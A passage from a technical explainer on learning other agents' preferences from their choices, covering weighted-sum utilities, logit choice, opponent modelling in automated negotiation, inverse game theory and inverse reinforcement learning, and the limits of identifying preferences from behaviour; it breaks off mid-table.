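where w is between 0 and 1. Deal A = (1, 0) has the best price and the slowest delivery, and deal B = (0, 1) is the reverse. The learner has only one number to find, while a table of counts would need separate data for every pair of deals.

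A weighted sum assumes that the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others. This is wrong for shoes, since a left shoe is worth much more to someone who also gets the right one. The learner can add a feature for having both, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra item. In their survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) found that many models of negotiators' preferences assume weighted sums, although real issues often interact.

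### Inference by inequalities

Suppose first that the customer always takes the better deal. If the customer picks A over B, then A is worth at least as much as B. This means w ≥ 1 − w, so w is at least 0.5.

Next, the customer picks D = (0.2, 0.9) over C = (0.5, 0.5). This means 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) must be at least 0.5, so w is at most 0.57. The two choices together narrow the range of w from 0–1 to 0.5–0.57. This range is the *feasible set*, the set of all utility functions compatible with the observed behaviour.

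The learner can sometimes predict a choice without knowing w exactly. Between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5), the customer should take the first deal if w is above 0.44, and every value in the feasible set is. Between (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.65), the customer should take the first deal only if w is above 0.54. The feasible set includes values on both sides of 0.54, so the learner can't predict this choice from the record.

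Some choices are also more informative than others. If the customer prefers a deal that is better on both features, the learner finds out nothing about w. A choice is most useful when the plausible values of w predict different decisions.

With more features, each choice from k options gives k − 1 inequalities. These are linear in the weights, so standard software can quickly find weights that satisfy thousands of them. Setting every weight to zero would make all options equal and satisfy every inequality, so the learner must rule this out, for example by requiring the weights to sum to 1. Several utility functions may still fit the same actions.

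A single mistake can leave the feasible set empty. If the customer picks B over (0.9, 0.2), w can be at most 0.47, which contradicts the first choice. The customer may have made a mistake, or may care about something other than the two features.

#### Uncertain and delayed results

The same approach works when the agent doesn't know exactly what the outcome of its action will be. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the learner knows the probabilities, this sum is linear in the unknown utilities, so each choice again gives a linear inequality.

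Suppose a courier can take a safe route and arrive on time, or a risky one and arrive either early or very late. Let early arrival have a utility of 1 and very late arrival 0. The courier takes the risky route when it has a 70% chance of early arrival, so arriving on time has a utility of at most 0.7. When the chance is only 40%, the courier takes the safe route, so arriving on time has a utility of at least 0.4.

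In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) generated constraints of this kind from an agent's decisions. According to Albrecht and Stone, they assumed that utility is a weighted sum of "subutilities", where the weights are known and the subutilities are not. They used a Bayesian prior to choose among the functions that satisfied the constraints. If the learner at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for the courier's on-time arrival, and two choices rule out values below 0.4 and above 0.7, the remaining values are still equally likely. On a day with a 60% chance of early arrival, the courier will take the risky route if arriving on time is worth less than 0.6, which has a probability of two thirds.

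Albrecht and Stone compare these constraints to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goals from long sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total, in which a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

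For example, suppose a robot goes to a charger three steps away instead of a sofa one step away, and γ is 0.9. If each place gives a single reward on arrival, then 0.9³ × r(charger) must be at least 0.9 × r(sofa), so the charger's reward is at least 1.23 times the sofa's. If both were the same distance away, the learner could conclude only that the charger's reward was at least as large as the sofa's.

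In a longer task, the learner can't feasibly compare the agent's behaviour with every alternative, since 100 situations with four actions in each allow 4¹⁰⁰ policies. But if the results of an action depend only on the present situation, the learner needs to check only that the agent couldn't gain by changing its action once, in any situation, and then carrying on as before. This takes 300 inequalities, provided the learner knows what the agent does in every situation.

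### Preferences and lookahead in board games

In a board game, a player's moves also depend on how far ahead the player looks. Suppose a checkers player captures a piece, allowing the learner to capture two in return, when a non-capturing move would have kept the numbers level. If the player looked only at the position right after its own move, it saw a gain of one piece, so the choice suggests that it values pieces. If it also considered the learner's reply, it saw a net loss of one piece, so the same choice would suggest that it prefers having fewer pieces.

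Carmel and Markovitch, who also developed the automaton method described earlier, therefore inferred the utility function and the search depth together. The utility of a position is a weighted sum of its features, and the method, as Albrecht and Stone describe it, works as follows:

1. The learner collects positions in which the opponent has moved, along with the moves.
2. It assumes a search depth and starts with some set of weights.
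3. It makes small changes to the weights, keeping those that improve the fit to the recorded moves, until no change helps.
4. It repeats this for each search depth and keeps the model that best explains the moves.

The learner then uses this model in its own search. Programs for such games usually assume that the opponent will find the best reply, but the learner can assume the reply that the model predicts. Against the checkers player above, it could offer a piece as bait whenever it can capture two in return.

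The search for weights may stop at a local maximum, and the method assumes that the opponent always makes the same move in the same position. It is also slow when the lookahead is deep. If there are eight legal moves in each position, each extra move of lookahead can make testing a set of weights eight times slower.

### Allowing for mistakes

Logit choice replaces the rule that the agent always takes the best option. If option a has utility u(a), its probability is

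P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / Σ exp(λ × u(b))

where the sum runs over all the available options b, and λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random. As λ grows, it picks the best option more and more reliably. Mistakes that cost little are more common than mistakes that cost a lot.

Return to the customer, and suppose that the learner considers only two candidates for the weights on price and speed, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). They start with equal probabilities, and λ is 5. The customer chooses A = (1, 0) over B = (0, 1):

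| Candidate weights | Utility of A | Utility of B | Probability of choosing A | Candidate's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, just as in a strategy library, except that here the types are utility functions.

The learner can now predict the choice between C = (0.5, 0.5) and D = (0.2, 0.9), even though a table of counts would have no data on that pair. The first candidate gives C a utility of 0.5 and D 0.34, so it predicts C with probability 0.69. The second gives C 0.5 and D 0.69, so it predicts C with probability 0.28. The weighted average of these probabilities is 0.89 × 0.69 + 0.11 × 0.28, or about 0.64.

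If the customer picks D, the first candidate's probability falls from 0.89 to 0.77. With strict inequalities, the learner would have to reject both candidates, because the first choice contradicts (0.3, 0.7) and the second choice contradicts (0.8, 0.2).

The conclusions depend heavily on λ, however. This is what the learner would believe after seeing only the choice of A:

| λ | Probability of the first candidate | Predicted probability of C over D |
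|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 20 | Above 0.999 | 0.96 |

The learner can estimate λ from the data only if it fixes the scale of the utilities. The formula uses only the product of λ and the utilities, so doubling λ and halving all the utilities gives the same predictions.

When there are many features, the learner can start from any weights and improve them step by step. For each recorded choice, it averages the options' features, weighted by the options' predicted probabilities, and subtracts the result from the chosen option's features. With equal weights on price and speed, the model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so the average features are (0.5, 0.5). The customer chose the option with features (1, 0), so the difference is (0.5, −0.5), and the learner raises the weight on price and lowers the weight on speed. For a fixed λ, the log likelihood of a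 weighted-sum model has no local maxima below the highest one, so this search can't get stuck at a lower peak.

The logit rule has a well-known problem with near-duplicates. If A and B have equal utility, each has a probability of one half. If the supplier then adds a second deal that is practically identical to A, the rule gives each of the three deals a probability of one third, so the chance that the customer picks an A-type deal rises to two thirds. A real customer's choice between price and speed probably wouldn't change because one deal was listed twice.

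### Learning preferences from bids

A negotiator's bids are harder to interpret than a customer's choices. A negotiator who always proposed their favourite deal would rarely reach an agreement, so most bids are not the bidder's favourite. To infer preferences from bids, the learner needs an assumption about how the other agent concedes.

Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, assume that the other agent starts with its best possible deal, worth 1, and then gives up about 0.05 of utility per round. The bid in round t should therefore be worth about 1 − 0.05t to the agent that makes it. The method gives a bid a probability proportional to

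exp(−(u(bid) − (1 − 0.05t))² / 2σ²)

where u(bid) is the bid's utility under a candidate utility function, and σ sets how closely the learner expects the agent to follow the assumed path.

A negotiation typically ends after 5 to 30 moves, so Hindriks and Tykhonov consider only a limited set of utility functions. Each function is a weighted sum of the agent's satisfaction on each issue. The weights depend only on how the agent ranks the issues, and with three issues they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. As the value of an issue increases, the agent's satisfaction rises steadily, falls steadily, or rises to a peak and then falls.

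Suppose a seller wants a high price and a late delivery date. In round 4, the seller still asks for the highest price but accepts a date that satisfies it only 40%. The assumed concession path puts this bid at 0.8. With equal starting probabilities and σ = 0.1, the learner reasons as follows:

| Seller's priority | Weights (price, date) | Utility of the bid | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
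| Price | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Date | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The learner concludes that the seller cares more about price. But if the seller actually gives up 0.1 per round instead of 0.05, the bid should be worth 0.6, which fits the opposite ranking exactly. The learner can use a larger σ to allow for such errors, but it then learns more slowly.

Other methods make weaker assumptions about concessions. Baarslag and colleagues describe one for negotiations over bundles of items, which assumes that the other agent never follows an offer with one it likes better. If the agent first asks for items X and Y, and later for X and Z, it probably values Y more than Z. This method, which again relies on inequalities, works however fast the agent concedes, but it reveals only the order of the agent's preferences.

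A still simpler method is *frequency analysis*. If the seller asks for the highest price in nine bids out of ten, the learner gives that price a high value. If the delivery date keeps changing from bid to bid, the learner gives the delivery date a low weight. According to Baarslag and colleagues, frequency analysis and Bayesian learning are among the most popular ways to model preferences in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between programs.

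#### Using the model to make offers

Hindriks and Tykhonov use the model to choose the learner's bids. Among deals equally good for itself, the learner proposes the one it expects the other agent to like most. It gives up some of its own utility only when it can't find a better deal for the other agent that keeps its utility the same. Both sides can gain from this, because each can concede on issues that matter more to the other.

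In one test, a dealer and a buyer negotiated over four issues with 30 possible values each, or 810,000 possible deals. The buyer always used the Trade-off strategy, which looks for bids similar to the other side's last one. The dealer used one of four strategies:

| Dealer's strategy | Dealer's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with knowledge of the domain | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian, without it | 0.83 | 0.76 |
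| Trade-off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ABMP, which ignores the buyer's preferences | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The dealer gained 0.05 compared with Trade-off, while the buyer lost almost nothing. In a job negotiation with five issues, only the Bayesian agents came close to a deal that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off.

The full method soon becomes too slow. With n issues and m possible satisfaction curves for each, it has to update n! × mⁿ candidates, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten issues and ten curves. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore also offer a version that learns each weight and curve separately, using its current best guess for the others. With ten possible values for each weight, that leaves 200 candidates. In a test with ten issues, this version reached a better agreement than Trade-off but performed about the same during the negotiation. Without domain knowledge, it also made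 some bids that were worse for both sides than its earlier ones.

These tests used only one type of opponent. They measured results rather than the accuracy of the learned preferences, which Hindriks and Tykhonov left for later work.

#### What the evaluations found

That is typical of the field. Of the works that Baarslag and colleagues survey, 36 measure the average utility of the agreements, but only seven compare the estimated preferences or weights with the true ones. Most researchers tested their models in their own setting against their own baseline, so Baarslag and colleagues could not determine which model is best. They recommend measuring both the model's accuracy and the negotiation results, since a good bidding strategy can produce good results even with a poor model.

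It isn't clear that a model always helps. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, point out that the top three programs in both the 2010 and 2011 competitions didn't model their opponents, yet beat programs that did. One possible reason is that a bad model can keep suggesting deals the opponent dislikes, which may be worse than having no model. The other is that the negotiations had a real-time deadline, so a program that spent longer updating its model could try fewer bids.

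These competition results don't show that modelling was useless, because the programs differed in many other ways. To isolate the effect of modelling, Baarslag and colleagues put different models into the same bidding strategy and compared them with a version that had no model and one that knew the opponent's true preferences.

### Fairness and social welfare

A utility function can also include what happens to others. The father in the first section who would rather lose to his four-year-old has a utility function in which the child's payoff counts for more than his own.

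Ya'akov Gal and colleagues modelled people's choices in this way in 2004. Albrecht and Stone report that Gal's team used games that people played only once and represented each player's utility as a weighted sum of social factors such as fairness and social welfare (the total payoff of all players).

Suppose a player can choose between two outcomes. The first gives both players 6, and the second gives this player 9 and the other 2. A model based only on the player's own payoff predicts the second. If the player takes the first, either of these functions could explain it:

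- own payoff − f × (difference between the payoffs), with f at least 0.43
- own payoff + v × (total payoff), with v at least 3

A second choice can show whether a player cares about fairness or about the total payoff. If the options are 5 each, or 6 for this player and 10 for the other, a player who cares about fairness takes 5 each, while one who cares about the total takes 6 and 10.

People differ in how much they care about such things, so Gal and colleagues used expectation-maximisation again to learn several sets of weights, called profiles. This time, the hidden variable was each person's profile.

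For a new player, the learner starts by weighting each profile's prediction by that profile's share of the population. If 60% of people are selfish and take the unequal outcome with probability 0.9, and the other 40% take it with probability 0.2, the learner predicts that the new player will take it with probability 0.62.

Actions are easier to interpret in games that people play only once. In a repeated game, even a selfish player may share equally, because the other player could retaliate later. A learner that didn't account for this would mistake strategic sharing for a preference for fairness, and would predict badly in the last round, when retaliation is no longer possible.

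### When both agents act strategically

The methods above mostly treat the other agent's situation as fixed, but in a game the best action depends on what the other players do. Suppose that two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and driver 1 goes while driver 2 waits. This shows only that driver 2 prefers waiting to a crash when driver 1 goes, not that driver 2 likes waiting.

*Inverse game theory* accounts for this by seeking utility functions that make the players' joint behaviour an equilibrium, or close to one. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, call this the inverse equilibrium problem. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action, so each observation gives a set of inequalities for each player, with the other players' actions held fixed.

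A small example shows how this works. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. Production is free, and the price is α minus the total quantity. The learner doesn't know α, but sees each firm sell 3 units. Each firm earns 3 × (α − 6). If one firm changed its quantity while the other stayed at 3, the most it could earn is (α − 3)²/4. The difference is what the firm could gain by changing its action:

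(α − 3)²/4 − 3(α − 6) = (α − 9)²/4

This is zero only at α = 9, so that is the learner's estimate.

Now suppose the quantities are 3 and 3.6. The possible gains become (α − 9.6)²/4 for the first firm and (α − 10.2)²/4 for the second. No value of α makes both zero, so these quantities aren't an exact equilibrium for any α. The learner can still choose α = 9.9, which minimises the sum of the two gains. In equilibrium each firm produces α/3, so the learner predicts 3.3 units each. If it knows that demand will soon raise α by 3, it can also predict the new quantities, 4.3 each, without having seen the firms under those conditions.

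#### Fitting imperfect equilibria

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, turn this idea into a general method. Their *suboptimality loss* is the total that the players could gain by each changing only their own action, averaged over all the observations. The method works as follows:

1. The learner starts with a guess for the unknown parameters.
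2. For each observation, it calculates every player's best response to what the others actually did.
3. It compares the features of these best responses with the features of the observed actions.
4. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the players' possible gains, and repeats.

The adjustment resembles the one for logit choice, which also compares the features of the observed action with those the model predicted. If the utilities are linear in the unknown parameters, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Fitting also never requires calculating an equilibrium, which can be much slower than finding a best response. Feik and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the curvature of the payoffs, reducing the loss to zero also reduces the prediction error to zero.

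The main alternative method uses the slope of each player's payoff instead of possible gains. At an equilibrium, a small change in a player's own action should not raise that player's payoff, so the method searches for the parameters that come closest to meeting this condition.

Feik and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 simulated economies, each with 20 firms selling in up to seven markets. They gave each method the firms' quantities under 20 demand conditions and used it to predict the quantities under 50 new ones. They also supplied the firms' capacity limits and the general form of their profits, but not the parameters of demand and cost. With accurate data, both methods predicted almost perfectly. When random errors in the quantities exceeded about 5%, the other method's prediction error rose sharply, while the new method's rose much more slowly. With noisy data, extra observations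 made the new method's predictions more accurate but the other method's less accurate.

Feik and colleagues attribute this to how the rival method handles contradictory data. It can make all the slopes small by choosing parameters for which profits hardly depend on the firms' actions. These parameters seem to fit the noisy observations, but a nearly flat profit function is useless for prediction. The new method has no advantage over the rival if each player's payoff is linear in its own action, because the two methods' losses are then identical.

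The test data came from true equilibria with random errors added, and the learner knew the correct form of the profit functions. Players who are still learning may be far from equilibrium, with errors that are less random. In the match between two players using fictitious play, both played rock 61 times in a row. An observer who assumed this was an equilibrium would have to conclude that neither player preferred winning with paper to tying with rock. In fact, both wanted to win but were responding to earlier moves.

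#### Choosing an equilibrium concept

The Nash equilibrium also assumes that players choose independently. If two drivers each independently go half the time, they will crash in a quarter of their encounters. With a traffic light, each can still go half the time without crashing. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player receives a recommended action based on a shared signal, and no player can gain by choosing a different action.

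*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares ways of inferring utilities when two players have two actions each. One method finds the utilities and the correlated equilibrium that make the observed actions most probable. Another assumes that each player makes a logit choice in response to the other's last action, and estimates each player's rationality parameter.

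The first test used a game of chicken with data drawn from a correlated equilibrium. After 2,000 observations, the correlated method's estimated weights were off by an average of 0.084, compared with 0.131 for the logit method and 0.126 for an older correlated-equilibrium method. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. Guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an error of 0.15, and only the correlated method did much better. At 1,000 observations, the logit method's error rose to 0.433 and its estimate of the rationality parameters jumped from 0.5 to 2. This suggests that estimating the rationality parameters and the weights together can be unreliable.

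They then simulated traffic at a crossing without lights. When the drivers received instructions from a signal, the correlated method predicted 86.4% of their actions correctly and the older method 41.8%. When the drivers acted without a signal, neither method fitted the data well. The logit method predicted 72.6% of actions correctly, whether it estimated the rationality parameters or fixed them at 1. But with the estimated values, 1 for one driver and 3 for the other, it more closely matched the true frequency of each combination of actions, including how often both drivers went at once.

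## Can observed actions show what an agent wants?

Observed actions can only partly show what an agent wants. Even a complete, error-free record of an agent's choices fits many utility functions, and some of them rank the outcomes in opposite orders. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, because all these functions predict the same choices.

### Different utilities, same choices

A woman who can have tea or coffee every morning always takes tea. Her choices fit a utility of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, but they fit a utility of 0 for both just as well, because if she doesn't care what she drinks, every choice is optimal. Games have the same problem. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that any behaviour is an equilibrium if all payoffs are zero.

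Utilities of 101 and 100 would also lead her to take tea, since adding the same amount to every option leaves the differences unchanged. In a game, the added amount can depend on what the other players do. For the two drivers at the crossing, adding 50 to both of driver 2's options whenever driver 1 waits doesn't change driver 2's choice between going and waiting, because driver 2 doesn't control driver 1. So we can't tell from these choices how much driver 2 wants driver 1 to wait, which would matter if driver 2 could honk to influence driver 1.

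Under the logit rule, an agent with a utility of 1 for tea, 0 for the other option and a rationality parameter of 2 chooses tea with a probability of 88%. The probability is the same if the utilities are 2 and 0 and the rationality parameter is 1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, note that an observer can't tell a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from an erratic one in a high-stakes game.

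Delayed rewards add another ambiguity. Imagine a café that charges 9 at the door, pays customers 1 for every further step they stay, and gives them 10 when they leave. If rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, going in and leaving one step later yields −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Staying forever yields −9 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is also 0. Every plan totals 0, so an agent whose utility function includes these amounts behaves exactly like one whose function leaves them out. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is −10 inside the café and 0 outside. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a single environment determines the rewards only up to such a potential, however rich the data.

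A rival's behaviour can also make it hard to tell what a firm wants. Suppose a firm enters a market that its rival enters half the time. Entering may be worth 10 without the rival and −4 with it, or it may be worth 3 either way. Both average 3, so either could explain the decision. Liu and Lin (2026) show in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that no amount of data on how actions change future conditions can separate such cases if the rival's policy does not vary enough. If the rival starts to enter 90% of the time, entering is worth −2.6 under the first explanation and still 3 under the second.

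### Preferences and ways of deciding

All these examples assume that the agent is trying to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is the joint product of a utility function and a way of deciding, which they call a *planner*. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.
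2. Many pairs of a planner and a utility function produce the same behaviour. In fact, *any* utility function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough.
3. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't lead to the right one.
4. The learner therefore needs assumptions about the agent that it can't get from observation.

The tea drinker is enough to illustrate the second premise:

| Utility of tea | Utility of coffee | Way of deciding | Choice |
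|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest utility | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest utility | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Take tea regardless of utility | Tea |
| 0 | 1 | Take tea regardless of utility | Tea |

The first agent maximises a utility function, and the agent in the second row minimises the negative of that function. They will make the same choice from any menu, so offering them more drinks won't distinguish them.

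The third premise is surprising because a preference for simple explanations usually rules out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the behaviour. One combines a utility of zero for everything with a planner that outputs the observed policy. Another assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that maximises utility.

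They then argue that a sensible pair is more complicated because it must specify every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational.

This is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. They make a good case that the sensible pair is complicated, but they also need to show that something simpler generates the same behaviour. If people do pursue goals imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might well contain those goals and imperfections. One could also object that the argument proves too much. A list of everything that has happened fits the evidence as well as the laws of physics do, but few people conclude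 from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

An explanation that reverses both the utility function and the rule for choosing actions is harder to dismiss, because a program that picks the action with the lowest utility is as short as one that picks the highest. Preferring the simplest explanation may even lead to the wrong one. If a commuter dislikes being late, the utility function is −(minutes late). Removing the minus sign makes the function one symbol shorter, but it then describes a commuter who wants to be late and always picks the train that makes them least late.

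### Assumptions about rationality

The usual reply is to assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. The logit rule with a positive rationality parameter, for example, rules out the explanation that the commuter wants to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some assumption like this is necessary. They think people share such assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what someone else wants. But they consider the logit rule too strong, because human mistakes are systematic. If a smoker keeps failing to quit, a learner using this rule will assign a higher and higher probability to the smoker not wanting to quit.

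Some methods estimate particular biases along with a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports that this can improve the inferred utilities, but that these earlier methods assume the person's policy stays fixed over time.

The necessary assumptions add up even when the way of deciding comes down to one unknown number. The method in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates the players' payoffs and their rationality parameter together. For a game played in a single situation, it requires that:

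- the game has two players and is zero-sum
- both players make logit choices with the same rationality parameter, each responding to the other's true action probabilities
- the payoffs are a weighted sum of features that the learner knows
- the learner knows the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares)
- the players don't choose uniformly at random, and their behaviour provides enough independent equations to determine all the weights.

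Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the rationality parameter times the difference in their expected payoffs. The method estimates these logarithms from the observed frequencies and finds the best fit, which gives only the product of the weights and the rationality parameter. Because the size of the weights is known, the method can then separate the two.

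Virk and colleagues tested this on simulated games with ten actions per player and weights of size 1. With 10,000 observations, the average error in the weights was 0.12. An earlier method that needs the rationality parameter in advance had an error of 0.14 when given the true value, 0.50 when given twice the true value and 1.04 when given half of it. Halving or doubling all the weights would produce errors of 0.5 and 1 respectively, so the earlier method got the relative weights about right and only the scale wrong. The new method sets the scale by assuming the size of the weights. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated scale is wrong in proportion, but the relative weights remain accurate.

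### Several environments and other evidence

Another reply is to observe the agent under different conditions, which can separate utility functions that were indistinguishable before. In the café example, suppose that a visit is worth 4 and the learner has attached the charge of 9 to trying the door, with the 9 returned if the door opens. If the door starts to jam half the time, an agent without these extra amounts expects to gain 2 from each attempt, so it keeps trying. An agent with them expects 2 − 9 + 0.5 × 9 = −2.5, so it stays outside.

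Liu and Lin work out how much variation a learner needs to see. If a game has M situations and the payoffs can depend on the rival in K independent ways, the learner must see at least (MK − 1)/(M − 1) different rival policies, rounded up. With two situations and a rival that is either in or out, the learner needs to see three policies. If the payoffs can depend on the rival's actions in any way, the learner also needs data from two environments in which actions have different effects. More of one kind of variation can't make up for too little of the other.

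Meeting these counts may still not be enough. Rivals who enter with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies but reveal very little. Liu and Lin checked whether data from 241 US airline routes could show how Southwest's presence affects American Airlines' payoffs. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so there was little variation to learn from. Even the most favourable estimate of an effect that depended on Southwest had an uncertainty range about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour.

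An agent that maximises a utility function and one that minimises its opposite behave identically in every environment, so varying the environment doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. They suggest looking inside the agent instead. In their example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a program, someone reading the code could tell which by checking whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. But the reader would have to be sure that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled at all.

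### Choosing one utility function

A learner that needs a single answer can pick one by a fixed rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the original proposal, *maximum margin*, which looks for the utility function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by the widest possible margin. If utilities must lie between −1 and 1, the tea drinker gets 1 for tea and −1 for coffee. This rules out the constant function, but it makes a slight preference look strong.

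The *maximum entropy* rule instead selects the most random behaviour that matches chosen features of the record. Suppose a traveller can take trains of 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and the learner knows only that the average trip lasts 25. The traveller might take the two faster trains equally often, or the fastest three times out of four and the slowest otherwise, since both patterns give that average. Maximum entropy gives the three trains probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. These are logit choices in which each extra minute lowers utility by about 0.083, with the rationality parameter set to 1. The rule adds no pattern that the average doesn't require, but using it here still means assuming that travel time is the feature that matters.

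Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare ways of acting on the agent's behalf in a new situation. Picking any utility function that fits the observed behaviour is often too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious. They recommend averaging over a bounded part of the set of utility functions that fit. Because expected utility is linear in the utilities, the learner only has to plan with the average function.

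The supplier's customer had a weight on price between 0.5 and 0.57. If the supplier must ship either (0.8, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.65) without asking, the second deal is better at the average weight of 0.536, because the first is better only above 0.538. Asking the customer would be wiser when the margin is this thin. The result also depends on how the learner distributes its initial probability over the utility functions. Lazzati and Metelli show that the popular choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, implicitly makes some policies more likely than others.

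### Keeping the whole feasible set

The learner can also keep the whole feasible set and choose a function later. Barbara and colleagues favour this approach because different uses may require different functions, and knowledge gained later, such as that the game is symmetric, can narrow the set. The learner still has to exclude the constant function.

A tiny change in behaviour can greatly change the exact feasible set. Suppose the tea drinker's choices are always optimal. If she never takes coffee, tea is worth *at least* as much to her as coffee, but if she takes coffee one morning in a million, the two must be worth *exactly* the same. No one could tell these cases apart from a realistic record of her choices. Barbara and colleagues therefore either assume a minimum probability for every action the players use, or allow the players to fall slightly short of the optimum.

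*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) avoids the sharp boundary by scoring each utility function on how much the agent would have lost, according to that function, by acting as it did. If someone takes tea on 90% of mornings, a utility of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee gives an average loss of 0.1, and swapping the two utilities gives 0.9. A constant function gives no loss whatever the agent does, so it still gets a perfect score.

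### Changing the incentives

A learner with some influence over the situation can create choices that would distinguish between the remaining candidate utility functions. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) study a moderator, such as a navigation app, that can only give advice. The moderator announces the probability of each combination of recommendations, then privately tells each player what to do. Each player can infer something from the advice about what the others will probably do, and the moderator sees who follows it.

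At the crossing, suppose the app tells driver 2 to wait and varies the probability that it has told driver 1 to go:

1. At 50%, driver 2 waits.
2. At 25%, driver 2 still waits.
3. At 12.5%, driver 2 sometimes goes anyway.
4. The app keeps halving the remaining range and closes in on 20%.

At that point driver 2 is indifferent. An 80% chance of getting across sooner balances a 20% chance of a crash, so the crash must be four times as bad as getting across sooner is good. Observing driver 2 in ordinary traffic would have shown only which option driver 2 preferred at the usual risk.

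Alanqary and colleagues prove that this approach can recover the utilities in almost any game where no action is always at least as good as another. It cannot determine the scale of each player's utilities, or any amount added to them that depends only on what the others do. The proof requires players to sometimes choose each action that is at least as good as the recommended one. Alanqary and colleagues call this quantal response, but it differs from the logit rule, under which players also choose worse actions. If players always take their best action, some games remain indistinguishable whatever the moderator recommends. The model also assumes that players believe the announced probabilities and don't try to mislead the moderator.

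Learners with more power over an agent can use payments or their own moves to find out what it wants. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) describes a method that alternates between incentives meant to reveal preferences and incentives that are best according to the current estimate of those preferences. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the player who moves first chooses actions partly to learn from the other player's response.

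### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. Ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all the utility functions that fit the data lead to the same result. They do when used to predict more choices of the kind already observed. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a learner that already knows the agent's whole policy, so it can already predict her actions. The danger they describe arises when the learner tries to help her. For example, a robot that mistook the tea drinker for someone who always picks what she likes least would bring her coffee.

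Models that fit the observed choices equally well can make different predictions when the options or incentives change. For example, two models can both predict that the tea drinker takes tea 88% of the time. In the first, tea is worth 1 euro more to her than coffee and her rationality parameter is 2. In the second, tea is worth 2 euros more and the parameter is 1. If she is offered one euro to take coffee, the first model predicts that she will take tea half the time, because the euro cancels the difference in value, while the second predicts 73%.

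Removing an option can have the same effect. Here are two possible utility functions for a driver who can stop, slow down or go:

| Driver's action | Bolder driver: other waits | Bolder driver: other goes | More cautious driver: other waits | More cautious driver: other goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
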